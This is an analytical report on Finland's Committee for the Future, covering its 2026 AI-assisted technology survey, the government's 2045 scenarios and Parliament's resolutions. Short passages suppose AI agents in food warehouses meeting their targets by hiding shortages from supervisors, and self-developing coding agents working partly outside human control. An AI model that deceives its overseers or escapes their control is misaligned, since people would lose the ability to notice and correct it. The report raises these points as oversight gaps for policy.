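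The summary doesn't estimate the likelihood or size of any of these, so a new kind of insurance gets the same weight as a new kind of terrorism. The terrorism would presumably arise because an attacker who can send a robot does not have to die, or even be in the country. The damage would vary enormously with what the robot carried and how many robots one person could direct, which a security official would need to know. The summary's general conclusion from the lists is that the robots could widen the gap between people who have access to their benefits and people who do not.

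The summary is better on control. Most of the leading developers are American or Chinese, and the authors ask what Europe should do if the robots' decisions follow values that are hidden or that buyers cannot change. A robot might have to choose, for example, between obeying its owner and helping a stranger who has fallen. They compare early purchases of robots to Finland's choice of the F-35 fighter, because both tie the buyer to one supplier's technology for decades. They mention Bhutan's approach as one option, which is to be selective about new technology and put social values first. A decision that takes decades to reverse is much less serious than an irreversible one, but the advice to think before buying applies to both.

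The policy section also differs from the 2018 survey's search for a hundred laws to help people adopt new technologies. Björkroth and colleagues concentrate on possible harms because, in their view, reducing harm usually takes political action. They add that many of the benefits need it too.

### A survey for machines to read

While the team worked on the pilot, AI companies introduced "deep research" modes, in which a language model searches the web, reads what it finds and writes a report with references. The team could now use AI to find technologies as well as to assess them. The social media group behind the earlier surveys had missed whole subjects that none of its members followed, whereas a model searches for every subject on its list. The new project, which used AI in most steps, ran from 2025 to 2026, according to EPTA.

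Björkroth, Linturi and colleagues (2026) had two aims for the survey in *Societal transformations 2026*. They wanted to update the picture of the technologies most likely to change society, and to find out how far AI can carry out the whole method under explicit analytical constraints. They sorted the hundred technologies into twelve groups. A summary of about 90 pages presents the results first by network and then by technology, and is followed by a methods chapter and the conclusions. The evidence is in over 2,000 pages of appendices.

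There are six attachments, and together they give the outline of the workflow:

| Stage | What the attachments contain |
|---|---|
| Defining the technologies | Descriptions that guided the search for evidence on each technology |
| Gathering evidence | An entry for each technology with references, a maturity assessment and the fields it is likely to affect |
| Defining the networks | Descriptions that guided the forecasts of effects on society |
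| Forecasting effects | The expected effects of the technologies on each network, from passenger transport to power structures |
| Scoring | Criteria for maturity and for the impact of a technology on a network |
| Summing up | A table of the hundred technologies against the twenty networks |

The fixed descriptions and criteria are the main constraints on the model. Without them, it could use a different definition of "health care" or "mature" each time. They also allow an outsider to repeat a step with the same inputs. The earlier surveys depended on the private judgement of a few scorers, which nobody could repeat.

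Björkroth and colleagues describe each technology as a bundle organised around a bottleneck, meaning an advance that could remove a technical, economic, institutional or operational obstacle in several fields at once. This is a good way to find technologies with large effects, but some obstacles also protect people. Few groups could make a dangerous virus today, partly because the laboratory work is difficult, and an advance that makes this work easy for vaccine developers may make it easier for everyone else. A survey of obstacles to remove should therefore also cover who could do harm if each one were removed.

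The authors designed the appendices "first and foremost to be read by AI systems". They gave every entry the same structure and published the entries as a data package with instructions, so that readers can connect them to an AI model of their choice. Linturi made a ready version for ChatGPT, called RTI-GPT, which anyone with a free account can question. The authors chose ChatGPT because in spring 2026 it let users share such tools for free. They warn that free accounts get only a basic mode, and that answer quality varies between models even with identical data and instructions.

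The survey came too late to have much direct influence on Parliament's answer to the government. According to the Committee for the Future's minutes, *Pöytäkirja TuVP 18/2026 vp* (2026), members received a draft programme on 17 April 2026 for a launch event on 27 May. Parliament approved the eight resolutions that same day. However, the committee had a preview of the survey and quoted the leading results in its April report.

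### The leading technologies

According to the survey's forecast, worldwide broadband, cooperating multi-agent AI and reliable AI systems will change value creation most over twenty years. Tulevaisuusvaliokunta describes all three as taking AI deeper into the workings of society. Neural networks ranked first in 2018, so the new list mostly continues the old one, but the focus has shifted from whether machines can learn to how they will work together, where people will be able to reach them and whether they are reliable.

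Multi-agent AI consists of several AI programs that divide a task and coordinate their work. For example, one might forecast how much bread a town will buy tomorrow, another order the flour and a third schedule the ovens. *Radical Technology Inquirer (RTI) -tulosten tulkinta ravinnontuotannon ja ravitsemuksen tulevaisuudesta* (Höyssä, 2026), a statement to Parliament on the survey's results for food, gives the most detailed public account of how the survey treats multi-agent AI. Höyssä co-wrote the survey and is the committee's permanent expert, so her statement is a reliable guide to what the survey contains but not an independent opinion of it.

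She says AI ranked high because the method favors technologies with broad uses, and AI can support new ways of working in practically every network. Almost any general form of AI was therefore bound to rank near the top, so the ranking is weak evidence that multi-agent AI in particular will matter more than, say, a new kind of battery.

To support the method, Höyssä points out that neural networks have begun to reshape society since 2018, through streaming recommendations, speech recognition, medical image analysis and generative AI. Generative AI is the best example, because millions of people already used streaming recommendations and speech recognition when the 2018 survey came out.

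Reliable AI systems probably rank in the top three for the same reason as the other two technologies, which is that every industry could use them. Their high rank is still encouraging, since making AI dependable could prevent a great deal of harm. The ranking shows how much a technology may change society by 2045, but for safety it matters more whether reliable systems arrive before companies hand important work to groups of agents. Multi-agent AI already has a maturity score of 6 out of 7.

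Höyssä's table gives the scores of the nine technologies most central to new ways of producing food, along with the main danger that the survey connects with each of them in the food network.

| Technology | Maturity out of 7 | Danger for the food system |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperating multi-agent AI | 6 | Failures that hit many sites at once |
| Self-driving vehicles | 6 | Cyberattacks or outages that quickly affect the availability of food |
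| Scientific discovery by AI | 5 | Poorly controlled experiments |
| Humanoid and general-purpose robots | 5 | Dependence on one supplier, accidents, shared software faults |
| Synthetic biology and designed microbes | 5 | Biosafety, dominance of a few platforms |
| Next-generation gene editing | 5 | Conflicts over biosafety, public acceptance and trade |
| Cultured meat | 5 | A few companies control the key inputs |
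| Worldwide tracing of supply chains | 5 | Small producers cannot afford the data requirements |
| Gene drives against pests | 3 | Side effects or resistance spread beyond the intended area |

On the 2018 scale, 3 means a laboratory prototype and 6 means a technology that is on sale. Höyssä notes that the survey describes developed countries in general and that nobody has adapted the results to Finland. This matters for food, because a technology that suits a greenhouse in Spain may be too expensive to use in Finland in January, when the greenhouse has to be heated.

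### Agents, gene drives and the loss of control

The 2018 method left out indirect effects. The new survey traces first-, second- and third-order effects, which is an improvement because most of the serious dangers are third-order. In the food system, for example, the first-order effect of multi-agent AI is that coordinated machines replace scattered human monitoring and routine work in kitchens, greenhouses and warehouses. In the second order, human work shifts to supervision, and whoever controls the coordinating software gains strong structural power. In the third, shared software can make the food system more resilient but also more likely to fail in many places at once.

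Both halves of the last claim can be true. Suppose one company's agents run most of Finland's food warehouses. If a fire closes one warehouse, the agents can redirect its deliveries within minutes. But if an update makes them misread the date, every warehouse may throw away its fresh food on the same morning. The first survey's rule for such cases, set in 2013, was that only local risks are acceptable. Shared software at this scale would break that rule. The damage could be extreme if it lasted for weeks in winter, but people could repair it if enough of them still knew how to run a warehouse.

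The entry, as Höyssä presents it, covers agents that break down and owners who become too powerful, but not agents that work well towards a goal nobody intended. If food agents learned to meet their targets by hiding shortages from their supervisors, for instance, no outage would alert anyone. This kind of failure could become permanent in more powerful systems, because the people who are supposed to correct it would be relying on the systems for their information.

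This problem fits best under power structures, the survey's last network. But both regimes the 2018 survey gave for that network are ways for people to govern themselves, and neither describes a society that can no longer take power back from a company or a machine. The food entries come closer, since in eight of the nine, value or control moves towards whoever owns the software, data, patents or key equipment. A country can still break up a monopoly or train its own staff, but this gets harder as the old skills and competitors disappear.

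Two of the biology entries in the chapter on food have implications far beyond food. According to the survey, scientific discovery by AI could greatly shorten research cycles and speed up both useful breakthroughs and poorly controlled experiments. Synthetic biology would make microbes programmable, so that designed yeast in a tank could produce a protein that now comes from a cow. The entry calls biosafety a major question of governance. Neither entry, as Höyssä presents them, describes what an accident or an attack would look like. But the two technologies are more worrying together than either is alone, because AI can quickly suggest and test designs that synthetic biology can then build. The table, like the one from 2018, has no cell for such a combination.

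The clearest case of an irreversible outcome is the gene drive. An animal normally passes a given copy of a gene to half of its offspring. A gene drive copies itself onto the matching chromosome, so nearly all the offspring inherit it. In the simplest model, with random mating and no harm to carriers, the share of gene copies without the drive is squared each generation. If a laboratory releases enough insects to give the drive a share of 1 per cent, the share without it starts at 0.99. After seven generations it is 0.99¹²⁸, or about 28 per cent, and after nine it is below 1 per cent. An insect with ten generations a year would reach that point in less than a year.

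Real gene drives would spread more slowly, and resistance could stop them. But the calculation shows why a small release, or an escape from a laboratory, is so different from spraying a field. A farmer can stop using a pesticide, but by the time a country regrets a gene drive, it may have spread to insects in neighbouring countries. Even a second drive to undo the first would leave the population genetically changed. The survey raises the questions of reversibility and liability across borders, and says that strong negative feedback could follow if side effects spread. It names and explains the danger well, but does not estimate how likely the spread is. The low maturity score will also keep gene drives low in the ranking if impact is still multiplied by maturity, as it was in 2018.

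After the nine entries, Höyssä's statement lists four risks and challenges for the food network as a whole, which she also compiled from the survey: rules designed for large producers, technological uncertainty, consumers' suspicion of modified or robot-made food, and unclear safety standards and liability in decentralised production. The list omits most of the dangers described a page or two earlier, including failures across many sites, outages that spread to the food supply and gene drives that cross borders. Excessive regulation, however, is on the list of obstacles. A member of Parliament who read only the lists would think that the main problems were consumers' suspicion and excessive regulation.

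### What a machine-written survey gains and risks

The greatest gain from using a language model is breadth. An expert on transport may know little about food, and few experts have time to consider all twenty networks. A language model has been trained on text about all of them and can fill 2,000 cells for a small fraction of the cost of workshops. Because the survey is inexpensive to repeat, the committee could update it every year, or run the scoring ten times to see which results change. It would have been unreasonable to ask the 2018 scorers to repeat their work in this way.

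People would have needed weeks to write down the worst plausible outcome for each pairing and whether anyone could undo it. A model can draft 2,000 such answers in a day or two, and experts could then concentrate on the most alarming ones, so the workload is no longer a reason to leave the question out. The entries that Höyssä reports routinely cover first-, second- and third-order effects but not this question. Björkroth and colleagues found in the pilot that the answers depend on the questions, so this would be the most useful one to add.

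Invented sources are the best-known danger. During the committee's hearings for its April 2026 report, experts warned that language models cite sources inaccurately and make things up convincingly, and that AI agents may produce research faster than people can verify it. The experts were talking about the information environment in general, but the second warning also applies to a 2,000-page appendix.

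In the pilot, the authors kept the prompts and the model's responses as a record of the process, and in 2026 they attached references to the entry for each technology. This makes checking possible, but somebody still has to do it. A program can find out whether a web page exists, but a careful reader is needed to notice when the survey describes a factory as open and the company's press release only announced plans for it. Such a mistake could raise a technology's maturity from 5 to 6, which would increase its total by a fifth under the 2018 formula.

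The committee could judge the quality of the references from a random sample. If a student checked a hundred of them and found no errors, the committee could be fairly confident that fewer than about 3 in 100 of all the references were bad. At fifteen minutes each, that would take 25 hours. However, references support only the account of where a technology stands now. No source can confirm a forecast about 2045, so readers have to judge the reasoning behind it.

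Shared bias is harder to detect. The experts in the 2018 workshops could disagree with each other, whereas 2,000 answers from one model are more like the answers of a single very well-read person. The food entries may show this bias. Eight of the nine predict that control will become more concentrated, and five of the nine third-order effects pair a benefit with a danger in much the same way. The reader cannot count the eight entries as eight separate pieces of evidence, because a model that has learned that a thoughtful analysis mentions platform power and ends on a balanced note would write the same thing whether or not the food industry is heading for concentration in eight different ways.

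Because the model's answers were unoriginal, the authors made it answer from particular viewpoints. The pilot suggests that this makes the answers more varied, but it doesn't make them more accurate. A model that underestimates how easily a gene drive could escape will do so whether it answers as a farmer, a shopper or a regulator. Asking models from several companies would help more, although they were trained on many of the same texts. The committee could then consult a human expert where the models' scores differed widely.

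The last problem is that hardly anyone will read the evidence. At two minutes a page, the appendices would take about 67 hours to read, or nearly nine working days. The summary has less than a page for each of the hundred technologies and twenty networks, and the list of risks for food shows what can get lost in so short a text. Björkroth and colleagues answer that interested readers can consult the appendices, and that an AI system with a map of the material can find the relevant parts for everyone else.

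For many purposes, RTI-GPT is better than a printed book. A member of Parliament could ask it which of the hundred technologies might cause irreversible damage and get an answer covering all twenty networks in about a minute. Readers of the 2013 survey had to search for the threats themselves. But if the entries do not address a question, the chatbot may answer it from its general training, and that answer will look much like a finding of the survey.

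Errors can also build up over the two stages. If 95 per cent of the entries are right and the chatbot reports 95 per cent of them faithfully, about 90 per cent of its answers will be right. A careful human reader would catch some of the mistakes, but a model similar to the one that wrote the entries is less likely to, because the same errors may seem plausible to both. A member who plans to use an answer in a debate should therefore ask for the entry number and read the paragraph in the appendix. For gene drives or multi-agent AI, where a mistake could matter most, there are twenty short passages to read, one for each network.

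## The Government Report on the Future and Parliament's answer to it

The committee can turn its findings into demands on the government mainly by answering the Government Report on the Future. Finnish governments have submitted such a report in every electoral term since 1993. All twelve ministries wrote part one of the current one, Valtioneuvosto's *Tulevaisuusselonteon 1. osa* (2025), which looks ahead to 2045. (Valtioneuvosto is the Finnish name for the government.)

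### How a round works

Part one is a broad study of how the world around Finland may change. For part two, the government chooses one theme and proposes measures. Each part goes through the same steps:

1. Officials from the ministries draft the report.
2. The government approves it and submits it to Parliament, where the prime minister presents it in an opening debate.
3. Parliament refers it to the Committee for the Future and invites other committees to comment.
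4. The Committee for the Future hears experts, writes its answer and proposes resolutions.
5. The full Parliament debates the answer and votes.
6. The government decides what to do about each resolution, reports on its progress every year, and takes the resolutions into account in the next report.

The current part one came out in September 2025, and Parliament voted on its answer eight months later. Sixteen committees had the chance to comment, and seven did, including those for defence, the environment and agriculture. The committees for foreign affairs, finance, communications and intelligence oversight did not comment, although the report deals at length with war, public debt, digital networks and foreign interference.

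### What the 2022 resolutions changed

In 2022 the government submitted part two of its report, on the prospects of the next generations (VNS 16/2022), and Parliament adopted the resolutions the committee proposed in its answer (TuVM 1/2022). One resolution required officials to write part one of the next report without political steering. They were to base it on evidence, involve the public, and describe the drivers of change, the uncertainties and several alternative scenarios. Another called for open public discussion of the big long-term questions while the ministries were preparing a report and after they finished it.

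An older resolution also influenced the new part one. Parliament had asked for scenarios in which a change in the global system is permanent or lasts very long, and in which international cooperation does not develop as Finland hopes. Parliament added that preparing for such futures does not conflict with pursuing the official goals. This reassurance was useful because a ministry whose policy depends on NATO and the EU may not want to publish a scenario in which both collapse, since allies might read it as a lack of confidence.

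The ministries did what Parliament had asked. Their officials wrote the new part one together. International cooperation has weakened or collapsed in three of its four scenarios. The ministries and the Erätauko foundation, which promotes public dialogue, also held 40 discussions with more than 300 people from 51 places.

According to Valtioneuvosto, the National Audit Office found in 2022 that a reformed way of preparing the report had already improved cooperation between ministries. Parliament's resolutions that year therefore deserve only part of the credit. They confirmed a change that was already under way, but they also made it harder for a later government to return to the old method.

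### From 26 drivers to four scenarios

The officials began with 26 drivers of change, which they described in a separate analysis of almost 500 pages in November 2024. These include competition between great powers, ageing populations, the loss of biodiversity and the weakening of the rule of law. Only two are technological. One is the growing importance of space, and the other covers all disruptive technologies, from AI to biotechnology, which the committee's own surveys divide into a hundred entries.

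The officials then rated how uncertain each driver was and how much it could affect Finland, and examined which drivers influenced each other most. This gave them 14 critical uncertainties: the EU, the United States, China, Russia, security, the global economy, the green transition, planetary boundaries, technology, skills, values, well-being, migration, and democracy with the rule of law.

For each uncertainty, experts in a workshop used a grid with two axes to describe four possible developments up to 2045. For Russia, one axis is whether its imperial ambitions succeed, and the other is whether its political system rests on institutions or on one person. If the ambitions succeed and institutions carry them on, the result is "fascist Russia". If they fail and power still depends on one person, the regions drift apart.

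Fourteen uncertainties with four branches each allow 4¹⁴ combinations, or about 268 million. The officials looked for branches that could plausibly occur in the same future and grouped them into four scenarios:

| Scenario for 2045 | Security branch | Technology branch | Main features |
|---|---|---|---|
| World of Cooperation | Safe world | Techno-optimism | Strong international rules, few wars, falling emissions |
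| World of Tech Giants | Uncertain security | Techno-dynasties | Companies run infrastructure and influence states |
| World of Blocs | Security for the few | Techno-struggle | Rival American and Chinese camps, failed climate agreements |
| Crumbling World | Existential insecurity | Techno-recession | Ecological collapse, famine, broken alliances |

Every branch appears in exactly one scenario. This covers the whole table, but the worst branches mostly end up together. The Crumbling World has the worst security and the weakest technology, while the scenarios with powerful AI have better security. No scenario therefore combines highly advanced AI with a threat to Finland's existence, although two rival blocs racing to build military AI could produce that combination.

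The officials designed the table in modules that they can update separately, so filling this gap would take little work. A fifth scenario might combine techno-struggle with existential insecurity and keep most of the other branches from the World of Blocs.

### Advanced AI in the scenarios

AI is powerful in three of the four scenarios, but in all four it remains a tool used by companies, governments or criminals.

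In the World of Cooperation, AI has reached a high level of intelligence and decision-making by 2045. Between 2030 and 2034, states agree through the United Nations on rules for developing and using it, and general AI takes a big leap forward. The ministries mention this leap in one sentence and do not describe its consequences. That is far too little, because a machine that could do most of the work of scientists, officials and military planners would change every other row of the table.

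The scenario The World of Tech Giants has the fullest account of how people could lose power through AI. In the late 2020s, the EU weakens its rules for fear of falling behind, and monopolies form in some critical sectors. Digital currencies later make it harder for states to collect taxes. By the late 2030s, the tech giants strongly influence national and international decisions, and in the 2040s they replace public services in some places. They also control large parts of the internet, energy networks, logistics and health care. The scenario includes an invented headline about whether decision-making has escaped from the people.

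Each of these steps makes the next one easier to take and harder to undo. A state that has lost much of its tax income will struggle to hire its own experts, and without them it cannot easily take over a system that a company has run for ten years. Valtioneuvosto also warns that AI systems used in global governance could move decisions into closed private systems without public oversight. The danger here is misuse of AI or overreliance on it. The scenario does not consider whether the companies themselves might lose control of their systems.

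In this scenario, the ministries consider it essential for Finland to get into the winners' camp, and recommend building relationships with the largest companies while avoiding harmful dependence. They also want states to work together as a counterweight to these companies. But every country that makes its own deal with a company weakens the states' joint bargaining position, and the ministries do not suggest how Finland should choose when the two aims conflict.

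In the World of Blocs, the United States and China have both developed advanced AI, and China uses it to control its citizens. In the Crumbling World, progress has slowed and some technology has gone backwards, but governments still use AI to restrict rights and spread false information. The four lists of what Finland should do today include investing in AI skills, helping to write international standards and protecting children from harmful algorithms. None of them includes testing the most advanced AI systems for dangerous behaviour or making sure that people can switch those systems off.

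### What "existential insecurity" means

The phrase "existential insecurity" refers mainly to the survival of states. In the Crumbling World, Finland's independence and existence are under threat. Russia attacks and occupies areas it considers part of its sphere of influence, the danger of nuclear war has grown, and by the early 2040s the alliances based on NATO and the EU have broken down.

Besides war, the scenario includes most countries leaving the Paris climate agreement in the early 2030s. Later in that decade, populations of pollinating insects collapse, an uncontrolled pandemic begins, and criminal groups take over some states. By the 2040s, large amounts of methane have escaped from the seabed, the oceans no longer absorb carbon, and people in Europe are dying of hunger.

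The scenario describes an extreme catastrophe, and part of it is irreversible, since the ministries describe global warming as permanent. They do not discuss whether the catastrophe could end in human extinction or whether civilisation could recover. Among the scenario's opportunities for Finland, they write that existential crises make the population better at coping with crises, so they must mean crises that most people survive.

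The recommendations for this scenario still include several measures that would help against the gravest risks. Finland should work to stop the spread of weapons of mass destruction and put money and attention into keeping ecosystems and the climate from passing tipping points. The ministries recommend acting early, as a precaution, because the damage could be so large. They also want the country to prepare for a time when the state can maintain only the most critical infrastructure.

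The World of Blocs scenario contains another extreme danger. After global climate agreements fail, the blocs try to control the weather and climate themselves, partly to gain an advantage over each other. A fictional headline reports that this has weakened the Asian monsoon and put the food and water of billions of people at risk. The cause is clear, and the harm could be far greater than anything that could happen to Finland alone. But the ministries write in their list of risks only that the risks of climate modification are not under control, and none of their proposals for this scenario directly addresses climate modification.

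### Wild cards without odds

The ministries asked Karlheinz Steinmüller, a German specialist, to write the chapter on wild cards, which gives nine examples:

- a union of African states becomes a superpower;
- Russia breaks up;
- the Atlantic current stops and Europe cools by about 5°C;
- people in rich countries live to 160;
- space debris destroys nearly all satellites;
- great powers begin an arms race in space;
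- the World Wide Web splits into national networks;
- private digital money replaces central banks;
- electronic referendums replace party politics.

Space debris is an example of how an accident can get out of control. Each collision between satellites creates thousands of fragments, which cause more collisions, until communication, navigation and observation from space stop working.

The chapter does not test the four scenarios against the nine wild cards. In the World of Tech Giants scenario, for instance, solar power stations in space supply energy, so the same accident could cut off electricity as well as navigation. Steinmüller writes that a fuller analysis would set out causes and consequences and estimate likelihood at least roughly. The ministries also acknowledge this weakness and plan to improve how they handle wild cards.

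None of the nine surprises is about advanced AI or an engineered virus. The ministries had commissioned such a list, so an AI system that its developers cannot control would have fit more easily here than anywhere else in the document.

### Two rounds of hearings

The Committee for the Future answered the government's report on 22 April 2026, in Tulevaisuusvaliokunta's *Valtioneuvoston tulevaisuusselonteon ensimmäinen osa Strateginen toimintaympäristöanalyysi sekä skenaarioita vuoteen 2045* (2026). It heard experts in two rounds, and in the first, in autumn 2025, it asked them about the quality of the government's work, its usefulness and what it left out. The members then chose seven themes for the spring round: thinking about the future, different views of the changing world order, the threats and opportunities of AI, the Arctic, environmental measures with several benefits, a fair green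 transition, and the long-term effects of the ecological crisis. Holding the general round first let the committee spend the second on subjects that the first experts thought the government had covered too thinly.

All the experts considered part one systematic and of high quality, but too general. The report gives no probabilities, has little about Latin America or most of Asia, and pays more attention to great powers than to changes within Finland, such as its low birth rate. Some experts pointed out that it does not discuss who would gain or lose in each future, because it describes the futures in terms of states and large institutions.

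The committee took up this last criticism and connected it with extreme risks. It thought the report mainly describes futures as a state and its officials would see them. From that perspective, tipping points, epidemics, volcanic eruptions and solar storms look like wild cards, somewhat separate from the "real" foresight, and even the effects of radical technology may be left out.

This explanation is convincing. Four of the 14 uncertainties are named after the EU or a great power, and diplomats know how to analyse what those actors want. That skill doesn't help with a solar storm, which is also outside every ministry's daily work, so it easily ends up in an appendix. But the problem partly comes from Parliament's demand in 2022 that officials write part one. Keeping politicians out made the work more reliable, but it also left officials to decide what was important. Inviting people from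 outside the state to challenge a draft would reduce this bias without giving politicians control of the text.

Several ministries told the committee that they produce plenty of foresight, but that it has no systematic link to budgets. Financial planning still relies largely on information about the past. Officials spend so much time collecting material that they have less time to compare options, and some ministries' leaders do not require them to use foresight at all.

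### Demands on timing, dialogue and generations

The committee proposed eight resolutions. Anna Kontula, the Left Alliance member who chairs it, told Parliament that three of them concern how Finland should do its work on the future.

The first resolution keeps the two reports per term but reverses their order. The ministries are to finish the broad analysis and scenarios about a year before an election, through joint and continuous foresight, so that everyone works from the same information. The parties can then choose a leading theme when they negotiate a new government, and the government can write its report on that theme at the very beginning of the term, early enough to start the proposed measures before the term ends. The stated purpose is to make both reports more useful and effective by tying them more closely to the government's programme and the rest of the administration's work.

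The current timetable shows why this makes sense. Finland's last parliamentary election was in April 2023, and the next is in April 2027. In April 2026 the committee still expected part two of the report at the end of Parliament's spring session. A government that proposes measures in the summer of 2026 has less than a year to carry them out before the election, and the next government may have other priorities.

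The new schedule will take time to have its full effect, because the date one year before the 2027 election had already passed when Parliament voted. The parties will therefore negotiate using the September 2025 analysis unless the ministries update it, and the first broad report under the new schedule would be due around spring 2030. Publishing early also risks leaving the report outdated by the time it is used, since a field such as AI can change a great deal in a year. The ministries' planned digital platform, with continuous updates, could help.

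The second resolution requires the government to use citizens' dialogues with civil society groups to assess the report's questions from the point of view of everyday life as well. This follows directly from the 40 discussions the ministries had held. The experts liked them but could not tell how the results had influenced the scenarios or priorities. Giving participants a finished scenario to examine is a clearer task. For example, a group of nurses and parents might notice that a plan for a long power cut does not say who will look after hospital staff's children.

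The eighth resolution calls on the government to advance an act on responsibility between generations, which both the committee and an expert group at the Ministry of Education and Culture had proposed. The act is to strengthen young people's weakened faith in the future, support people in starting families, and reinforce the fundamental rights of future generations. It must also consider other species and what the planet can sustain.

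In 2024 the committee had suggested considering such an act. In 2022 Parliament had asked only for better foresight and better assessment of how laws affect later generations, so the new demand goes much further. The argument for it is that people not yet born cannot vote, and that their interests should not depend on the goodwill of whoever is in power. Elections and yearly budgets push politicians towards problems that voters can already see.

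The experts supported the general aim but raised difficult questions about the content. Future generations will disagree among themselves, as people do today, so no single body can speak for all of them, and their interests should not automatically come before those of the living. A very general act might let ministries add a paragraph about the future to every bill and change nothing else. Strict enforcement by one authority or court could make that body's narrow view of the future binding on everyone. Some experts therefore preferred a looser act that keeps Parliament involved and provides enough money for proper assessments.

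An act of this kind could matter a great deal for irreversible risks, because later generations would bear most of the loss. For example, it could require ministries to state whether a decision might cause permanent harm and how likely that is. The resolution does not settle whether the act would do this, and it explains more about why Finland should have the act than about what officials would have to do differently.

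Of the other five resolutions, one concerns preparing for AI and continual crises, and another concerns adapting food supplies and critical functions to ecological crises. The remaining three call on the government to look across administrative boundaries for opportunities that support renewal and new kinds of business, to secure Finland's competitiveness in skills, technology and sustainable growth, and to promote the participation of children and young people.

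### The debate of 27 May 2026

Parliament debated the answer for about an hour, according to the minutes (Eduskunta, *Framtidsredogörelse, del 1 Strategisk omvärldsanalys och scenarier för 2045*, 2026). Nine people spoke, and none opposed a resolution. Aino-Kaisa Pekonen of the Left Alliance wondered why so few members had come, given how much interest the committee attracts abroad.

Prime Minister Petteri Orpo of the National Coalition supported the new order of the reports. He said that a fresh analysis would have been very valuable when he led the last government negotiations, and that it could influence the parties' election goals if they all received it in good time. His support matters more than most because his office coordinates the report and he knows from experience when a prime minister can use it.

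Orpo was more careful about the act. He called it "at least worth investigating" and said the need was obvious, but he also said the task was not simple and would take resources. He suggested an inquiry as the first step. The resolution directs the government to advance an act, while Orpo offered to find out how one might work. A government could spend the rest of its term on an inquiry and still report progress to Parliament.

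Orpo and Timo Harakka, the committee's Social Democratic deputy chair, both cited surveys of young people. The share who were optimistic about their own future had fallen from 80 to 61 per cent in the 2024 survey, and the share who were pessimistic about the world's future had risen from just over a quarter in 2021 to about half in 2025. These figures are a good reason to worry about young people but a weaker argument for this act, because nobody in the debate showed that a law on assessing decisions would make young people more hopeful.

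Kontula spoke most strongly about irreversible harm, in a second speech given in her own name. She said that even in the best case, people alive today will leave their descendants a more hostile environment for hundreds of years, possibly more hostile than any humanity has known. She still found hope in the millions of people who work every day to improve the world, and compared the future to the buds trees carry through the winter.

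Ville Kaunisto of the National Coalition was more optimistic about technology. He compared AI to the car, which had to be invented before lawmakers could address its dangers with seat belts and driving licences. He argued that society should be brave and accept that it will sometimes fail. His comparison, like the committee's 2021 advice to tolerate mistakes, suits only dangers that society can correct afterwards. Other speakers mentioned AI in connection with jobs, inequality, hostile influence and the ownership of data, but nobody raised the possibility that people could lose control of AI.

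Parliament then adopted all eight resolutions. The final text is in its letter to the government, *Valtioneuvoston tulevaisuusselonteon ensimmäinen osa Strateginen toimintaympäristöanalyysi sekä skenaarioita vuoteen 2045* (Eduskunta, 2026). It differs from the committee's proposal only in the first resolution, where Parliament corrected two mistaken uses of "future deeds" to "future reports".

The act could also come about without the government's inquiry. Harakka told Parliament that all the political groups on the committee were drafting a bill together, and he hoped they would be unanimous about it, as they are about the committee's reports. They will have to settle questions the resolution leaves open, including who checks the assessments and what happens when a ministry ignores them.

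## Artificial intelligence and irreversible change in the 2026 answer

The Committee for the Future took evidence on the ecological crisis and on AI in the same few weeks of early 2026, and used both in its April answer to the government. The committee described three ways the climate could change irreversibly and how each would affect Finnish farms, power lines and hospitals. It also discussed manipulation, technical failures and job losses from AI, but wrote very little about irreversible harm from the technology.

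### The hearing on AI

The committee decided beforehand to concentrate on how people could use AI to influence what others think, and on what other effects the spread of AI agents (programs that can act with some independence) would have. It was also worried about young people's chances of finding work.

Eduskunnan tulevaisuusvaliokunta's *Pöytäkirja TuVP 6/2026 vp* (2026) lists three witnesses who spoke on 25 February: Juhani Eronen of the National Cyber Security Centre; Heidi Hanhijärvi of the European Centre of Excellence for Countering Hybrid Threats, which studies hostile acts short of war; and Anna-Mari Wallenberg, a cognitive scientist at the University of Helsinki. Juha Ilkka of the National Emergency Supply Agency sent a written statement, as did CRITICAL, a research project on young people's critical reading. The meeting took 80 minutes, including other business.

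Much of the evidence concerned manipulation. According to the committee's summary, convincing fake pictures and voices take less and less skill and money to make, and the truth can also be buried under masses of empty text. "Large behavioural models" can predict how groups of people will react to a message. Other programs can use what a person has left online to fit the message to that person's tastes and prejudices. Researchers had found that even a short conversation with a chatbot could persuade voters to change candidate, especially if the chatbot was polite. The committee also heard that somebody might already have fed language models large amounts of text that serves Russian and Chinese interests.

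In 2021 the committee warned that a program might soon hold millions of conversations with people who took it for a human. By 2026 the committee had evidence that such conversations can change votes. The damage could be serious, but most of it is reversible as long as the country keeps holding elections and people can still find out what happened. AI can also help counter disinformation, for example by detecting it in real time and tracing who is behind a campaign.

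The evidence on agents was more practical. An agent could guide people to the right public service at any hour and fill in their applications, so they would not need to know which office handles what. To keep agents safe, developers have to think carefully about how much independence, access, memory and use of other systems to give them. This is good advice however capable the agent is, because without access to the payment system it cannot take money out, whatever its goal.

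Legal responsibility is harder to assign. If an agent makes a wrong decision by itself, the fault could lie with the manufacturer of the AI system, the "integrator" that built it into a service, or the user. For example, if an agent fills in a housing benefit form wrongly and a family cannot pay three months' rent, the manufacturer can blame the integrator for giving the agent too much freedom, and the integrator can blame the manufacturer's model. Until lawmakers or courts settle the question, neither has a strong reason to pay for careful testing.

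The committee asked an expert for a separate statement on jobs. The expert reported that early-career employment in occupations exposed to AI had fallen by 16 per cent in the United States. Nothing similar had appeared in Finland or Denmark, perhaps because Finnish companies were slower to adopt AI. Young people have traditionally started with routine tasks, and AI could remove this "journeyman" stage. The expert recommended teaching students to judge and direct AI, and developing new ways to learn at work.

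The expert also pointed out that checking the quality of AI's work often takes experience. If junior jobs disappear and companies train hardly any beginners for fifteen years, few people will be left who can tell when the AI is wrong.

### A scenario for 2035

One expert organisation, which the committee does not name, submitted a scenario for 2035. In it, AI is a long production chain that runs from data and training to coding agents and into the critical systems of companies and public authorities. The chain depends on cloud services, specialised chips, suppliers and open-source components from several countries. A fault or break-in at one link could spread through the whole system.

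If a few large suppliers dominate, one supplier's fault, update or decision could affect hundreds of processes in several sectors at once. The committee's summary calls this a monoculture risk, a term from farming, where a single disease can destroy a field planted with one variety of potato. Even without a fault, a foreign company could cause the same disruption by deciding to withdraw its service. The more closely AI controls physical processes, the more direct the damage, so the organisation recommended investing in society's general ability to recover as well as in the security of individual systems.

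The scenario includes systems that develop themselves. Coding agents write, test and improve software that is already in use, partly without direct human control. Computing power and exact specifications of what the software should do matter more than finished software products. Self-developing systems that provide services end up racing against self-developing systems that attack them.

AI developers already use their own models for coding work. Systems that help to develop themselves may therefore arrive well before 2035.

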